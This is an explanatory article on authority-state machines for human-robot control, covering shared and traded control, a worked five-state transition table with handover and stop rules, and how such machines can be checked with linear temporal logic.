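# Authority-state machines for human-robot control: modes, transition events and handover

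## What control authority is and how a robot system can divide it

Some robots, such as surgical robots, undersea manipulators, powered wheelchairs and spacecraft arms, take commands both from a person and from their own software. Such a system needs a rule for whose commands the motors follow at each moment. An authority-state machine is one way to write that rule. It consists of a short list of states, each of which fixes who commands the robot, and a list of the events that move the system between them.

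An operator uses a joystick to steer a remote arm towards a bottle on a cluttered table. Halfway there, the software predicts her goal and starts to help, so the arm curves towards the bottle more neatly than she is steering it. No light signals the change, and she has no rule for whether pushing the stick left will still move the arm left, or whether letting go will stop it. She may never notice if the prediction is right, but if the software has picked the jar beside the bottle, she has to work out, with the arm already moving, how much control she still has.

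In a Carnegie Mellon University study, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) had eight students steer a robot arm towards objects on a table using a body-tracking system instead of a joystick. In one setting, the software took control once its confidence in the predicted goal passed a threshold. Some students kept moving with the arm and found that its motion matched their own very well. They did not realise that they were no longer in control, which did no harm while the prediction was right.

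### Authority, ability and responsibility

Control authority is the right to have the robot's actuators (its motors, brakes and gripper) carry out one's commands. It differs from ability, which is having the skill and the means to see what is going on, choose an action and perform it, and from responsibility, which is the duty to answer for the outcome. A person or program can have one of these without another. For example, an operator whose video has frozen may have full authority but almost no ability, and a collision-avoidance program may compute the right swerve but have no authority to make it. An operator may also have to answer for a bottle that the software knocked over.

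A sensible design gives nobody more authority than their ability supports, or more responsibility than their authority covers. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) asks for this kind of consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility. This requirement affects a familiar principle of automation design, that the human must always have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether the principle is correct depends on the context, since human capabilities are limited and authority is linked to responsibility.

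### Shared control

In shared control, human and robot commands act at the same time and the system combines them. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot, with α between 0 and 1

Here u_human is the operator's command, u_robot is the software's command, u is what reaches the motors, and α is the robot's share. Suppose the operator asks for 10 cm/s towards the bottle and the software, wary of the clutter, asks for 2 cm/s:

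- with α = 0.25, u = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 cm/s
- with α = 0.75, u = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 cm/s

Papers differ in whose weight α denotes. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write the same formula with α as the human's weight.

The share can vary. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that it should depend on the level of confidence in the software's prediction. One of their measures of confidence is c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm and α equals c, then α is 0.25 when the hand is 30 cm from the bottle and 0.75 when it is 10 cm away, so the two calculations above describe a single reach. Although the operator holds the stick at the same angle throughout, the arm slows from 8 to 4 cm/s.

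Designers can make this curve timid or aggressive. A timid α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the operator always keeps some influence. An aggressive α jumps to 1 early as confidence rises, giving the software full control. Either way, the blend can produce odd results when the two commands disagree. If the operator commands 10 cm/s to the left, the software commands 10 cm/s to the right, and α is 0.5, the commands cancel and the arm stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that such a standstill cannot trap the operator except in contrived cases, where the software either answers every possible input u_human with −k·u_human and sets α to exactly 1/(k + 1), or holds α at 1 while commanding no motion. Outside those cases, some next input will always move the arm, though not necessarily where the operator wants it to go.

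The operator and the software can also share control without a weighted average. The operator may command a gripper's position while the software commands its orientation, or both may push on the same steering wheel or stick, so that the operator feels the robot's contribution. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) makes this kind of feedback its first design rule, under which each party should perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, before the machine's motion reveals it. The joystick operator with no lamp and no force on the stick lacks this feedback.

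### Traded control

In traded control, the human and the robot take turns controlling the robot's actions. The blending formula reduces to u = u_human when α = 0 and to u = u_robot when α = 1. Traded control is therefore the special case of blending in which α takes only these two values and jumps between them.

That is true of the commands but not of the person giving them. Abbink and colleagues exclude traded control from their definition of shared control because the human temporarily leaves the control loop and then has to get back into it. The formula does not represent that return. They would still choose traded control where the operator has enough time to come back and respond adequately, since she can then safely attend to something else. But they worry that a robot's competence depends on the situation and can shrink quickly and unexpectedly, which makes it hard to decide in advance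 when control should be transferred.

Recent robotics research blends human and robot inputs more often than it trades control between them. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues classified 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found 32 that blend inputs and 12 that trade control. In the trading systems, a trade usually starts when the task reaches a step that the designer has assigned to the human, or when the robot's confidence falls below some limit. A fixed step lets the operator plan her time, but the system may call her every time for a job that seldom needs her.

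### States, events and transitions

Engineers commonly describe this kind of switching with a finite-state machine, a model of a system that is always in exactly one of a finite number of states. An event, such as a button press or a lost signal, triggers a transition from one state to another. A guard is a condition that must hold for the event to cause its transition. An entry action is something the system does when it enters a state. States that define who commands the robot and within what limits are called authority states.

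Two modes are enough for the bottle task. In human control, only the operator's commands drive the arm. Robot assist generally covers adding to, correcting or carrying out the operator's intended action, and here the software carries out the whole reach. Inputs from the joystick and one button trigger the transitions between modes.

| Current state | Event | Guard | Next state | Entry action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
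| Human control | Button press | Camera has the bottle in view | Robot assist | Set α to 1, turn lamp blue |
| Human control | Button press | Camera has lost the bottle | Human control | None |
| Human control | Joystick moves | None | Human control | None; the arm follows the stick |
| Robot assist | Joystick moves | None | Human control | Set α to 0, turn lamp white |
| Robot assist | Button press | None | Robot assist | None |

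The table has five rows because two states and two events make four pairs, and the guard splits one of them. Each situation has exactly one outcome, so the machine is deterministic. The operator in the opening example can now look up that letting go of the stick in robot assist does nothing, because the table doesn't list it as an event. That may be a bad design, but she can discover it before the arm moves. Real systems need more states, for asking the operator what she means, overriding a dangerous command and stopping.

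### Levels, handovers and mode confusion

A level of autonomy is how much of the task the robot decides and does by itself. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues describe a five-step scale. In teleoperation, the lowest step, the human commands every movement. In guided control, the human leads and the robot adds skills such as obstacle avoidance. In traded control, the robot does most tasks alone, but a human sometimes takes over completely. In supervisory control, the robot works nearly alone while a human watches and can stop or correct it. In teaming, the human and the robot both have full autonomy and communicate with each other.

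A level differs from an authority state. An arm at the traded step may switch repeatedly between human control and robot assist without any change in how the work as a whole is divided. In practice people mix up the two ideas. Kortenkamp and colleagues did so too when they had the operator pick a "level of autonomy" from a menu to set who would command the next action.

Handover is the transfer of control authority from one party to the other, including the receiver's readiness to use it. A transition can take one controller cycle, a few milliseconds, while the person who has just received authority is still looking for the joystick. Two pilots in a cockpit deal with this by having one announce that he is taking control and the other confirm it, so that both know who is flying. A robot that sets α to 0 and turns a lamp white has completed the transition, but the handover is incomplete if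 the person is not yet ready to take control.

Mode confusion means that the operator believes the system is in a different state from the one it is in. If she thinks the robot is in charge but its software has returned authority to her, nobody is steering. If she thinks she is in charge but the software is, her commands either compete with the software's or have no effect, as with the students who followed the arm. Conflict for control, in which human and robot repeatedly take control back from each other, is a separate problem and can occur even when neither is wrong about the state. The usual causes of mode confusion are forgetting the current state and missing a change that the operator did not start. The table above includes a minor source of possible confusion, because the same push on the stick steers the arm in one state and cancels the robot's help in the other.

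### Where the idea came from

The older source of these ideas is remote handling. In 1967 William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan published "Supervisory control of remote manipulation" in IEEE Spectrum. Under supervisory control, the human sets intermediate goals and the distant machine reaches some of them by itself, which helps when signals take too long for direct steering. Sheridan and William Verplank later distinguished sharing control from trading it in their work on undersea robots. According to Hagenow and colleagues, the term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the commands to fit.

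In the 1990s, Kortenkamp and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston developed software specifically for trading control. They started from an architecture called 3T, after its three tiers. The lowest tier holds skills such as grasping, the middle one sequences skills and monitors their results, and the top one plans. They wanted the robot to work alone until it reached a step that needed a person, then tell that person and wait safely until they were ready to accept control. It should also stop and ask for help when it detected an abnormal situation that the plan did not cover.

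They found it harder to return control to the robot than to give it to the human. While the human is in control, the robot's model of the world becomes outdated. The person may forget to secure a fastener that the next step relies on, or leave a tool at a slightly different angle, and a robot that resumes with an outdated model can do damage. They therefore kept the monitoring on during human control. In a simulated space station, a user who had taken over grasping a lamp with the robot's left arm commanded the right arm by mistake and picked up a fire extinguisher. The sequencer kept waiting for a left-arm grasp, and the user noticed the error and corrected it. A camera check of the right arm then recorded the extinguisher's new location.

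Operators could choose among three settings: autonomous, tele-operated, and a semi-autonomous one in which the robot asked before every action whether the human or the robot should do it. Only the human changed the setting. The constant asking was a drawback, and the designers' requirements included a way to release groups of actions at once. In a follow-up paper, *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues added a checklist display for a real arm that serviced an experiment bay. Each line showed an action, its status (pending, executing, successful or failed), who was responsible for it, when it ran and for how long, and the predicted result beside the actual one.

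### For and against explicit states

That checklist is a good argument for explicit states. A system can display them on a lamp labelled "robot assist", but an operator who reads α = 0.37 on a dial learns little about what her next push will do. Instructors can teach the states as a list, and investigators can read them in a log to see who held authority at the moment of a collision. Engineers can also check them. Five states and ten events make fifty pairs, which a reviewer can go through one by one, whereas α has infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

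One objection is that the change can be abrupt. With the earlier figures, a jump in α from 0 to 1 cuts the arm's speed from 10 to 2 cm/s in a single cycle. A designer can spread the change over half a second, but both commands act on the arm during that time, so the table needs to cover this period too.

Each independent on-off setting also doubles the number of possible modes. Ten settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is more than any operator can keep in mind. Designers have to limit the number of modes if operators are to learn them all.

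The most serious objection seems to be the loss of smooth blending. Selvaggio and colleagues think that when a robot adapts its own autonomy, a spectrum is generally more appropriate than discrete levels, because signals from the person, the task and the surroundings can change continuously. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that the share of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user. In their 2012 trial, when the software was heading for the wrong object, students took longer with the aggressive setting than with the timid one. The researchers estimated that the aggressive setting would be faster overall only if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. With eight students, that figure is rough, but the direction of the result makes sense, since a robot that takes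 full control on a wrong guess leaves more to undo.

This objection is much weaker if states and blending are handled at different layers. An authority state sets who commands the robot and within what limits, and a limit can be a range. Robot assist could allow any α up to 0.5, and going higher would require a named event and a change of lamp. The operator reaching for the bottle would know that the software was helping and that her own command still carried at least half the weight. She would not know the exact share at any moment, and designers disagree about how much that matters.

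## A specification with five authority states

The two-state table for the bottle task covers only a reach in which nothing goes wrong. It has no row for a colleague's hand in the arm's path, a failed radio link, or software that cannot determine which of two bottles the operator wants. Adding clarification, safety override and stop states gives the arm a defined response to each. The five-state machine below is an illustration that combines features of published designs. No standard prescribes it, and its numbers suit a slow arm on a table, not a car or a surgical robot.

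Published requirements are less specific. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including ISO, NASA and US aviation documents. One requires designers to notify the operator when the mode of a safety-critical operation changes. Another requires a deliberate restart after a detected failure. The taxonomy also requires procedures that specify the system's state before and after control passes between robot and human, but the designer still has to choose the states.

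### The states

| State | Who commands the motors | What the robot may do | What the operator sees | How it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | The operator alone (α = 0) | Predict her goal without acting on it | White lamp | Control returns from any other state | Help starts, a collision is near, or the arm has to stop |
| Robot assist | Operator and software together, with α at most 0.5 | Steer towards the predicted bottle | Blue lamp, bottle outlined on her screen | One bottle is clearly the likeliest goal, or she names one | The prediction weakens, she reclaims control, a collision is near, or the arm has to stop |
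| Clarification | Nobody; the arm holds its position | Ask one question | Flashing blue lamp, both bottles outlined | The prediction collapses and two goals are almost equally likely | She answers, reclaims control or lets 10 s pass; a collision is near, or the arm has to stop |
| Safety override | A safety function | Brake, whoever gave the command | Amber lamp and a tone | The software predicts a collision within 0.5 s | The path is clear and the stick is centred, or the arm has to stop |
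| Stop | Nobody; the brakes hold the arm | Report the cause | Red lamp, cause in words | Stop button, lost signal, or an override that does not clear | Deliberate restart |

Robot assist depends on predicting what the operator wants. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes systems that predict the target from the first joystick movements or from gaze and then guide the robot towards it. The paper also warns that too little autonomy leaves the user with a high workload, while too much can reduce her sense of control.

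α is capped because the software will sometimes pick the wrong bottle. Robot assist can start at a probability of 0.8, and if the probabilities are accurate, 20% of predictions at that threshold are wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa's rough limit for an aggressive takeover was a 16% error rate, so a full takeover at 0.8 probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

Clarification could be part of robot assist, with the arm still moving while it asks. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, give a formal reason for keeping the question apart from the motion. In their model a robot can execute an action, advise it, request authorisation for it or stay passive. The human can execute an action, evaluate a proposed one, request advice or stay passive. A function maps each pair of moves, in its context, to an outcome:

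ℑ((robot's move, human's move), (autonomy level, attention level)) = outcome, or ⊥ if the pair is not valid in that context

Suppose the robot advises reaching for the left bottle. If the operator is attentive, she considers the suggestion and accepts or rejects it. If her attention is low, she may not respond, and the system falls back on some other behaviour. In both cases the suggestion alone does not move the arm. In the model, the system can observe how attentive she is. An arm with only a joystick can't do this, and a 10 s timeout is a crude substitute.

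Rescue robots already ask questions of this kind. In the supervisory mode that *Hector UI* (2025) describes, the robot carries out its mission alone but may ask the operator to confirm that it has found a victim. The operator can pause or stop the mission at any time, but has to halt it before making a change that the current behaviour doesn't support.

### The transitions

| From | Event | Guard | To | Action | Announcement |
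|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state but stop | Stop button | None | Stop | Brake, cancel permission | Red lamp, "Stopped: button" |
| Any state but stop | No valid signal for 200 ms | None | Stop | Brake, cancel permission | Red lamp, "Stopped: signal lost" |
| Safety override | 5 s without release | None | Stop | Keep the brakes on | Red lamp, "Stopped: path blocked" |
| Human control, robot assist or clarification | Collision predicted within 0.5 s | None | Safety override | Brake, cancel permission | Amber lamp, tone |
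| Safety override | No collision predicted within 1 s, for 0.5 s | Stick centred | Human control | Release the brakes | White lamp, "You have control" |
| Robot assist or clarification | Reclaim button | None | Human control | Set α to 0, cancel permission | White lamp, "You have control" |
| Robot assist | Assisted bottle falls below 0.6 | Top two goals less than 0.1 apart | Clarification | Halt, start 10 s timer | Flashing blue lamp, "Left or right?" |
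| Robot assist | Assisted bottle falls below 0.6 | Top two goals at least 0.1 apart | Human control | Set α to 0 | White lamp, "You have control" |
| Clarification | Operator picks a bottle | None | Robot assist | Set its probability to 0.95, raise α gradually | Blue lamp, "Helping" |
| Clarification | 10 s without an answer | None | Human control | Cancel permission | White lamp, "No answer: you have control" |
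| Human control | One bottle at 0.8 or more for 0.5 s | Permission on | Robot assist | Raise α gradually | Blue lamp, "Helping" |
| Human control | Assist button | None | Human control | Switch permission on | Blue dot beside the white lamp |
| Stop | Restart button | Cause gone, stick centred | Human control | Release the brakes | White lamp, "You have control" |

Any combination of state and event not in the table leaves the state unchanged. The machine starts in stop, so the first movement after power-on also needs a deliberate restart.

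In the two-state version, pushing the joystick cancelled the robot's help. That can't work here, because the operator keeps steering throughout robot assist. She needs a separate button to reclaim control.

Permission is an on-off setting that decides whether robot assist may start by itself. When the user reclaims control, permission turns off until she presses the assist button. Otherwise, assist would soon restart, because if the software gives the left bottle a probability of 0.9 when she reclaims control, it will probably still give it 0.9 half a second later. She would have to reclaim control again, and she and the robot would be competing for control. If the prediction merely weakens, permission stays on, so assist can return by itself if the probability recovers.

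"Raise α gradually" means raising it over half a second. Robot assist already allows any α up to 0.5, so the table needs no extra state during the increase. Reclaiming takes effect immediately. With the commanded speeds from the earlier example, the arm's speed would go from 6 to 10 cm/s.

The announcements use sound as well as light because an operator watching the gripper may well miss a lamp. The requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected also include a rule from the US Code of Federal Regulations that warnings and cautions must reach a person through at least two senses.

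### Giving control to someone who is ready

Safety override, stop and clarification all lead to human control, which is sensible only if the operator is ready. If she were still pushing the stick from before the halt, the arm would lurch when the brakes released. Safety override and stop therefore end only when the stick is centred. After clarification she gets control at once, but the stick has no effect until it has passed through the centre.

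*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check in a bolting system for remote maintenance in places such as nuclear facilities, where a person can't easily reach a jammed bolt to fix it. A supervisor program divides the job into six steps: approach the bolt, identify its position, couple the driver to it, tighten it, release it and move away. The operator has to validate the result of each step before the next one begins. If something goes wrong, the supervisor returns the robot to the last known safe state, and the operator either repeats the step or takes over. Before each handover of control, the supervisor switches on the controllers that the new mode needs and brings the system to a safe state.

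To take over, the operator lines up a hand-held stylus with the tip of the bolt driver. The arm's controller also guards against a lurch by discarding any commanded position too far from the current one. The stylus transmits the forces at the bolt to the operator's hand.

In 20 trials with a simulated failure of the driver, an experienced operator needed 3 to 10 s to go from stopping the robot to having effective control. The operator tightened the bolt in 19 trials. In the other, the arm collided with itself and the operator did not notice, even though the screen showed the arm's full posture. The trials show that the recovery can work, but one trained person's results are not enough to predict how long others would take.

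Pagliara and colleagues did not really test the validation step. In another experiment, they simulated an error of about 4 cm in the bolt's estimated position, assumed that the operator had missed it during validation, and studied the recovery. The value of human validation depends on how often operators catch such errors. An operator who has approved fifty correct steps may check the next one less carefully.

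Another design puts a waiting state between robot control and human control. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robots at once, one walking the floor and the other steering remotely through a virtual-reality headset. When the floor operator or a predictive model calls for a takeover, the robot discards its queued actions and enters standby. It passes to human control only once the headset's data stream is active. An active stream confirms that the link works, but not that the remote operator has understood the scene.

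According to *Physical AI* (2026), a human takeover needs a defined transition and a time limit on the handover. The limit can be loose for the arm on the table, which stands still until the operator moves the stick, but not for a robot that has to keep moving or balancing.

### Which event wins

Two events can arrive in the same controller cycle. Suppose the controller checks for events every 10 ms. It goes through them in this order and acts on the first one that applies:

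1. Stop
2. Safety override
3. The operator reclaims control
4. Clarification
5. Robot assist

It doesn't store the others. If an operator presses the reclaim button just as the software predicts a collision, the override occurs and her press has no later effect.

The disputed part of this order is ranking safety override above the operator. The argument for it is that the operator may react too slowly. The override triggers half a second before a predicted collision, while the bolting operator needed at least 3 s to take effective control. An operator who already has her hand on the stick will be quicker, but she would still have to notice the danger and choose the right response.

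One argument against giving the override top priority is that sensors make mistakes. If a reflection looks like an obstacle, the arm brakes, waits 5 s and stops, and it can't restart while the reflection is there. Mavridou and colleagues treat human override as the last layer of control when automatic safeguards fail. The machine above doesn't provide that, because its operator can always stop the arm but can never force it to keep moving during an override. But some of the five experts they interviewed described situations, especially under time pressure, in which the robot has to supersede the human temporarily. Keeping the override on top seems right for an arm that works near other people, since a false alarm only causes a delay. A maintenance key that lets a technician move the arm slowly past a faulty sensor would resolve most of the cases where a false alarm keeps the arm stopped.

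Giving stop priority over safety override causes no problem here because the override only brakes. If the override could also swerve the arm, stopping partway through might leave the arm in the path of the person it was avoiding.

Zhai and colleagues also publish a priority list. It ranks the takeover signal first, then active human control, then a reset that locks the robot while someone rearranges the scene, and finally the robot's own next action. As above, commands from people come before the robot's, but this list has no entry for collision avoidance.

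### Hysteresis and timeouts

Robot assist starts at a probability of 0.8 and ends below 0.6. Using separate thresholds to enter and leave a state is called hysteresis. With a single threshold of 0.8, a prediction that alternated between 0.79 and 0.81 ten times a second would make the lamp flicker and the arm shudder. Requiring the probability to stay at 0.8 or more for 0.5 s filters out brief peaks.

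Both measures have drawbacks. At 10 cm/s, the half-second wait uses up 5 cm of a 40 cm reach before any help arrives. Help towards the wrong bottle also continues until that bottle's probability drops below 0.6. Between the two thresholds, the state depends on whether the probability is rising or falling: at 0.7, the operator has sole control if it is rising and shared control if it is falling. She can't work out the state from the scene, so she depends on the lamp.

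The override also has a gap between its start and end thresholds. It starts when a collision is 0.5 s away and ends only after 0.5 s with no collision predicted within 1 s. While the brakes are on, the prediction has to use the motion the operator is commanding. If it used the arm's actual motion, it would show no collision once the arm had stopped, unless something was moving towards the arm. The brakes would then release and the arm would move towards the same obstacle again.

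A timeout should lead to a state that is safe even if nobody is there. An unanswered question leads to human control because the arm then stays at rest until someone moves the stick. If the gripper were holding a pan of hot oil, stop might be better. Ten seconds may also be too short for someone who answers by eye movements or muscle signals, and each time she doesn't answer, she loses the robot's help until she asks for it again.

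### Latching and lost signals

Stop is a latched state. It persists after its cause has gone, until someone deliberately resets it. Safety override isn't latched, and the distinction has a close parallel in BUDD-e, a robot that leads blind and partially sighted people through a hospital. Li, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *BUDD-e*, fitted a two-wheeled delivery robot weighing about 40 kg with a tether and a handle that the user holds. Its supervisor has five states:

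- lost, when the robot's estimate of its own position is poor
- stopped for the user, when it has lost track of him, he has fallen too far behind, someone has requested a stop, or they have arrived
- stopped for the robot, typically because an obstacle blocks the way
- low speed, for setting off
- cruise, for normal travel

After a stop for the user, the robot may move again only once the user acknowledges the stop. After an obstacle stop, it resumes by itself as soon as it finds a clear path. Industrial practice also allows automatic resumption. *Physical AI* notes that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 permits it after some stops under defined conditions.

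The rule makes sense because a laser scanner can detect that an obstacle has gone, but not that a person who has just asked to stop is now happy to go on. The five-state machine is a little stricter than BUDD-e. After an override, it gives control back without a button press, but the arm stays still until the operator pushes the stick.

The moments after a restart also need care. BUDD-e has a low-speed state because, under the normal controller, users walked into the robot before it had picked up speed. In cruise, the robot takes the lower of the speed that would keep it at the right distance from the user and the speed that obstacle avoidance allows, so it can slow down for a pedestrian without changing state. The arm could slow down in the same way as a predicted collision drew closer, which would leave fewer cases for the override.

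Ten visually impaired volunteers tried BUDD-e and gave it an average of 85.75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The lowest score, 52.5, came from a man who hadn't felt secure after technical trouble with the tether. The three volunteers with some sight tended to anticipate the robot's guidance and sometimes came into conflict with it. In the final demonstration, five volunteers walked a route through the hospital, but staff acknowledged the start for them with a joystick, as the button planned for the handle had not yet been added. The demonstration therefore didn't test whether blind users would find the acknowledgement easy to give, or whether they might forget it and stand waiting for the robot to start.

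Latching is also tolerable only when stops are rare. When Pagliara and colleagues pressed a misaligned driver against a bolt under rigid motion control, excessive force triggered the safety stop in all 20 trials, and each one needed a manual reset. With a controller that yields to contact, none of 20 trials needed a reset. The stopping rule was the same in both cases, so how often an operator has to reset a latched stop can depend mainly on controllers that are not in the transition table.

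The lost-signal event stops the robot when no message has arrived for 200 ms. A message is due in every cycle, even if the stick hasn't moved. At 10 cm/s the arm travels 2 cm in that time, plus its braking distance. A shorter limit would reduce this distance but would turn brief radio dropouts into latched stops. The operator's console needs its own 200 ms timer, because a robot that has lost the link can't report that it has stopped.

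If communication fails, the bolting arm instead keeps following the last command it received. Its commands are positions, so it should go to the last one and stay there. The same rule would be dangerous for the arm on the table, whose commands are speeds, because that arm would keep moving at 10 cm/s.

### A fetch in eighteen seconds

In this example, the arm has to fetch one of two bottles. The figures are invented, and the probabilities for the two bottles add up to less than 1 because the operator may want neither.

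| Time (s) | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The operator steers between the bottles; left 0.50, right 0.42; permission on | Human control |
| 1.2 | Left reaches 0.81 and the 0.5 s count starts | Human control |
| 1.5 | Left slips to 0.78 and the count resets | Human control |
| 1.8 | Left reaches 0.83 and stays above 0.8 | Human control |
| 2.3 | The count is complete | Robot assist |
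| 3.0 | Left falls to 0.70 | Robot assist |
| 3.8 | She swings the stick to the right; left 0.45, right 0.40 | Clarification |
| 6.3 | She presses "right" | Robot assist |
| 8.0 | A colleague reaches across, with a collision predicted in 0.5 s; she presses reclaim in the same cycle | Safety override |
| 9.2 | The hand is gone, but she is still pushing the stick | Safety override |
| 10.1 | She lets the stick return to the centre | Human control |
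| 12.0 | She presses the assist button; right is at 0.93 | Human control |
| 12.5 | Right has stayed above 0.8 for 0.5 s since permission returned | Robot assist |
| 13.0 | The last valid message arrives | Robot assist |
| 13.2 | 200 ms have passed without another | Stop |
| 13.9 | The signal returns | Stop |
| 18.0 | She centres the stick and presses restart | Human control |

At 6.3 s her answer has to change the probability as well as the state. If the right bottle's probability stayed at 0.40, below the 0.6 threshold, robot assist would end in the next cycle. At 10.1 s the software may still give the right bottle more than 0.9, but control goes to her rather than back to robot assist, because she tried to reclaim control two seconds earlier and the colleague may have moved the bottle. If she wants the help, getting it back takes a button press and half a second.

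Whether the software asks a question at 3.8 s depends on how suddenly the prediction changes. The left bottle's value fell from at least 0.6 to 0.45 in a single update, which left two goals with nearly equal values, so the software asked. If the value had fallen gradually, the first reading below 0.6 might have been 0.58 against 0.30. With the values that far apart, control would have gone to the operator without a question, and she would already have been steering alone by the time they reached 0.45 and 0.40. This may be acceptable, since she hardly needs to be asked about her goal while she is steering towards it. But few people would predict this behaviour from the sentence "the robot asks when it is unsure", and a designer might find it only by working through a trace.

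The trace also contains eight changes of state in 18 s, so the operator has had to take in a new lamp or message about every two seconds. Engineers can predict each change from the written rules in the table, but she may not be able to do so in the middle of a reach.

### Nested states and history

The machine has five named states but six distinct conditions, because permission can be either on or off during human control. When it is on, the arm may start helping without warning. In each of the other four states, permission has only one possible value.

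Statecharts offer a tidy way to draw this. *Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) extends ordinary state diagrams with concurrency, communication and hierarchy, which lets a state contain other states. Human control would contain two states, "help available" and "help off", and a designer could draw the stop transition once, from a state that encloses all the states it applies to.

Concurrency means that separate parts of the chart are active at the same time. For example, the gripper is either empty or holding something, whoever is in charge. A flat diagram would need ten states to combine the five authority states with the two gripper states. A statechart puts the five in one region and the two in another, though the operator can still face ten different situations.

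Engineers can write such charts in SCXML, a notation published by the web standards body W3C (2015) that software can execute directly. Van Mierlo and Vangheluwe point out in *Statecharts* that the same chart may behave differently in different tools because the tools implement different variants of Harel's rules. In SCXML, an inner state's transition takes precedence over that of the state around it. If a designer attached the stop button to the outermost state and also used it to cancel the question inside clarification, pressing it during clarification would cancel the question and leave the arm free to move.

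A history transition returns a system to the nested state it last left. If human control, robot assist and clarification formed one group, a history transition out of safety override would put the arm straight back into robot assist. The machine above deliberately omits such transitions. History is more useful for the task than for authority. After a stop, the software could record that it was bringing the right bottle and offer to continue, while the operator keeps control. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, similarly recommends, for software agents, that a system keep a record of responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside its execution state. A bottle still in the gripper is one such commitment. The software shouldn't assume that the old plan still works, because the bottle may have fallen over. *Physical AI* notes that reaching a safe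 state doesn't establish that the rest of the task is feasible.

### Changing the robot's share mid-task

Robot assist could also contain two nested states. In one, α stays at or below 0.5. In the other, the software finishes the task alone, and the operator would enter this state only by pressing a button. Letting the user change how much the robot does is called adjustable autonomy.

*Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance* (Bustamante, Quere and colleagues, 2021) describes a control system built into two robots at the German Aerospace Center. EDAN is a wheelchair with an arm, which the user steers with a joystick or muscle-signal sensors, and Rollin' Justin is a humanoid. A task such as pouring has its own state machine, which moves from one phase to the next as the distance between bottle and mug passes set thresholds. In the first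 phase, the user's three input signals move the bottle. Later, two of them tilt the bottle and the third raises or lowers it. Geometric limits keep the bottle from tipping too far.

When the user presses a button, a program takes over these three signals and the system ignores the user's own. The program tries out many small movements in a model, picks the one that comes closest to triggering the next phase, sends it and repeats. Another press returns control to the user. Neither press changes the phase of the task, and the same limits apply to the user and the program.

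This partly solves the problem of the outdated world model that Kortenkamp and colleagues encountered at NASA. EDAN's software follows the phase of the task throughout, because the user's commands pass through the same state machine as the program's. But the state machine tracks only certain objects and distances, so the software could still miss an unexpected change elsewhere on the table.

The program completed 44 of 45 pouring trials on EDAN and 14 of 15 on Rollin' Justin. On EDAN it also grasped and released a bottle in 14 of 15 trials and opened a drawer in all 15. It was about as fast as an expert user, one of the researchers, and faster at bringing the bottle to the mug (5.7 s against 7.1 s). But these success rates are for starting positions inside a region the researchers had chosen. Pouring often failed from some positions outside it because the arm ran into itself or had too little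 room to manoeuvre. A button that users can press at any time therefore needs a guard that checks whether the robot can finish from where it is.

Experimenters triggered the switch at the start of each trial, and Bustamante and colleagues left user studies for later. The trials measure how well the program finishes a task once it has control. They can't show when a disabled user would choose to press the button, whether she would know afterwards who was in control, or how well she would take over again halfway through a pour. The EDAN, BUDD-e and bolting teams also didn't compare their systems with versions that lacked explicit states, so their demonstrations can't show that such states make handover safer or operators more trusting.

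## What can be proved about the transitions

The eighteen-second fetch is one run of the five-state machine. In another run, the operator could press the buttons in a different order, or the signal could drop out during the override. Engineers can't try every combination on a real arm, but they can check a mathematical model of the machine. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a safety architecture for autonomous robots, defines formal verification as assessing whether a system description satisfies a specification written in logic.

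### How model checking works

In model checking, engineers give software a model M, here the transition table, and a property φ. The software automatically explores every state the model can reach and reports whether M ⊨ φ ("M satisfies φ"). If M doesn't satisfy φ, the software returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that starts at power-on and ends by violating the property.

The five-state machine is small enough to search by hand. It starts in stop and can leave only through a restart, which leads to human control with permission off. From there, the assist button switches permission on, and a predicted collision leads to safety override. With permission on, a confident prediction leads to robot assist, and a subsequent collapse in confidence leads to clarification. Counting human control with permission off and on separately, the machine has six conditions, all reachable within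 four events of power-on, and any further event leads back to one of them.

### Five properties of the machine

Engineers often write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In LTL, a run is a sequence of steps. At each step the machine is in one state and may receive events, and the resulting state appears at the next step.

- □p means that p holds now and at every later step
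- ◇p means that p holds now or at some later step
- ◯p means that p holds at the next step
- ¬, ∧ and ⇒ mean "not", "and" and "if … then"

| Property | In LTL |
|---|---|
| One commander at a time, except in robot assist | □((operator ∧ software) ⇒ assist) |
| Pressing the stop button always leads to stop | □(button ⇒ ◯stop) |
| Only a restart ends stop | □((stop ∧ ◯¬stop) ⇒ restart) |
| No endless cycle between robot assist and safety override | ¬(□◇assist ∧ □◇override) |
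| Every clarification ends | □(clarification ⇒ ◇¬clarification) |

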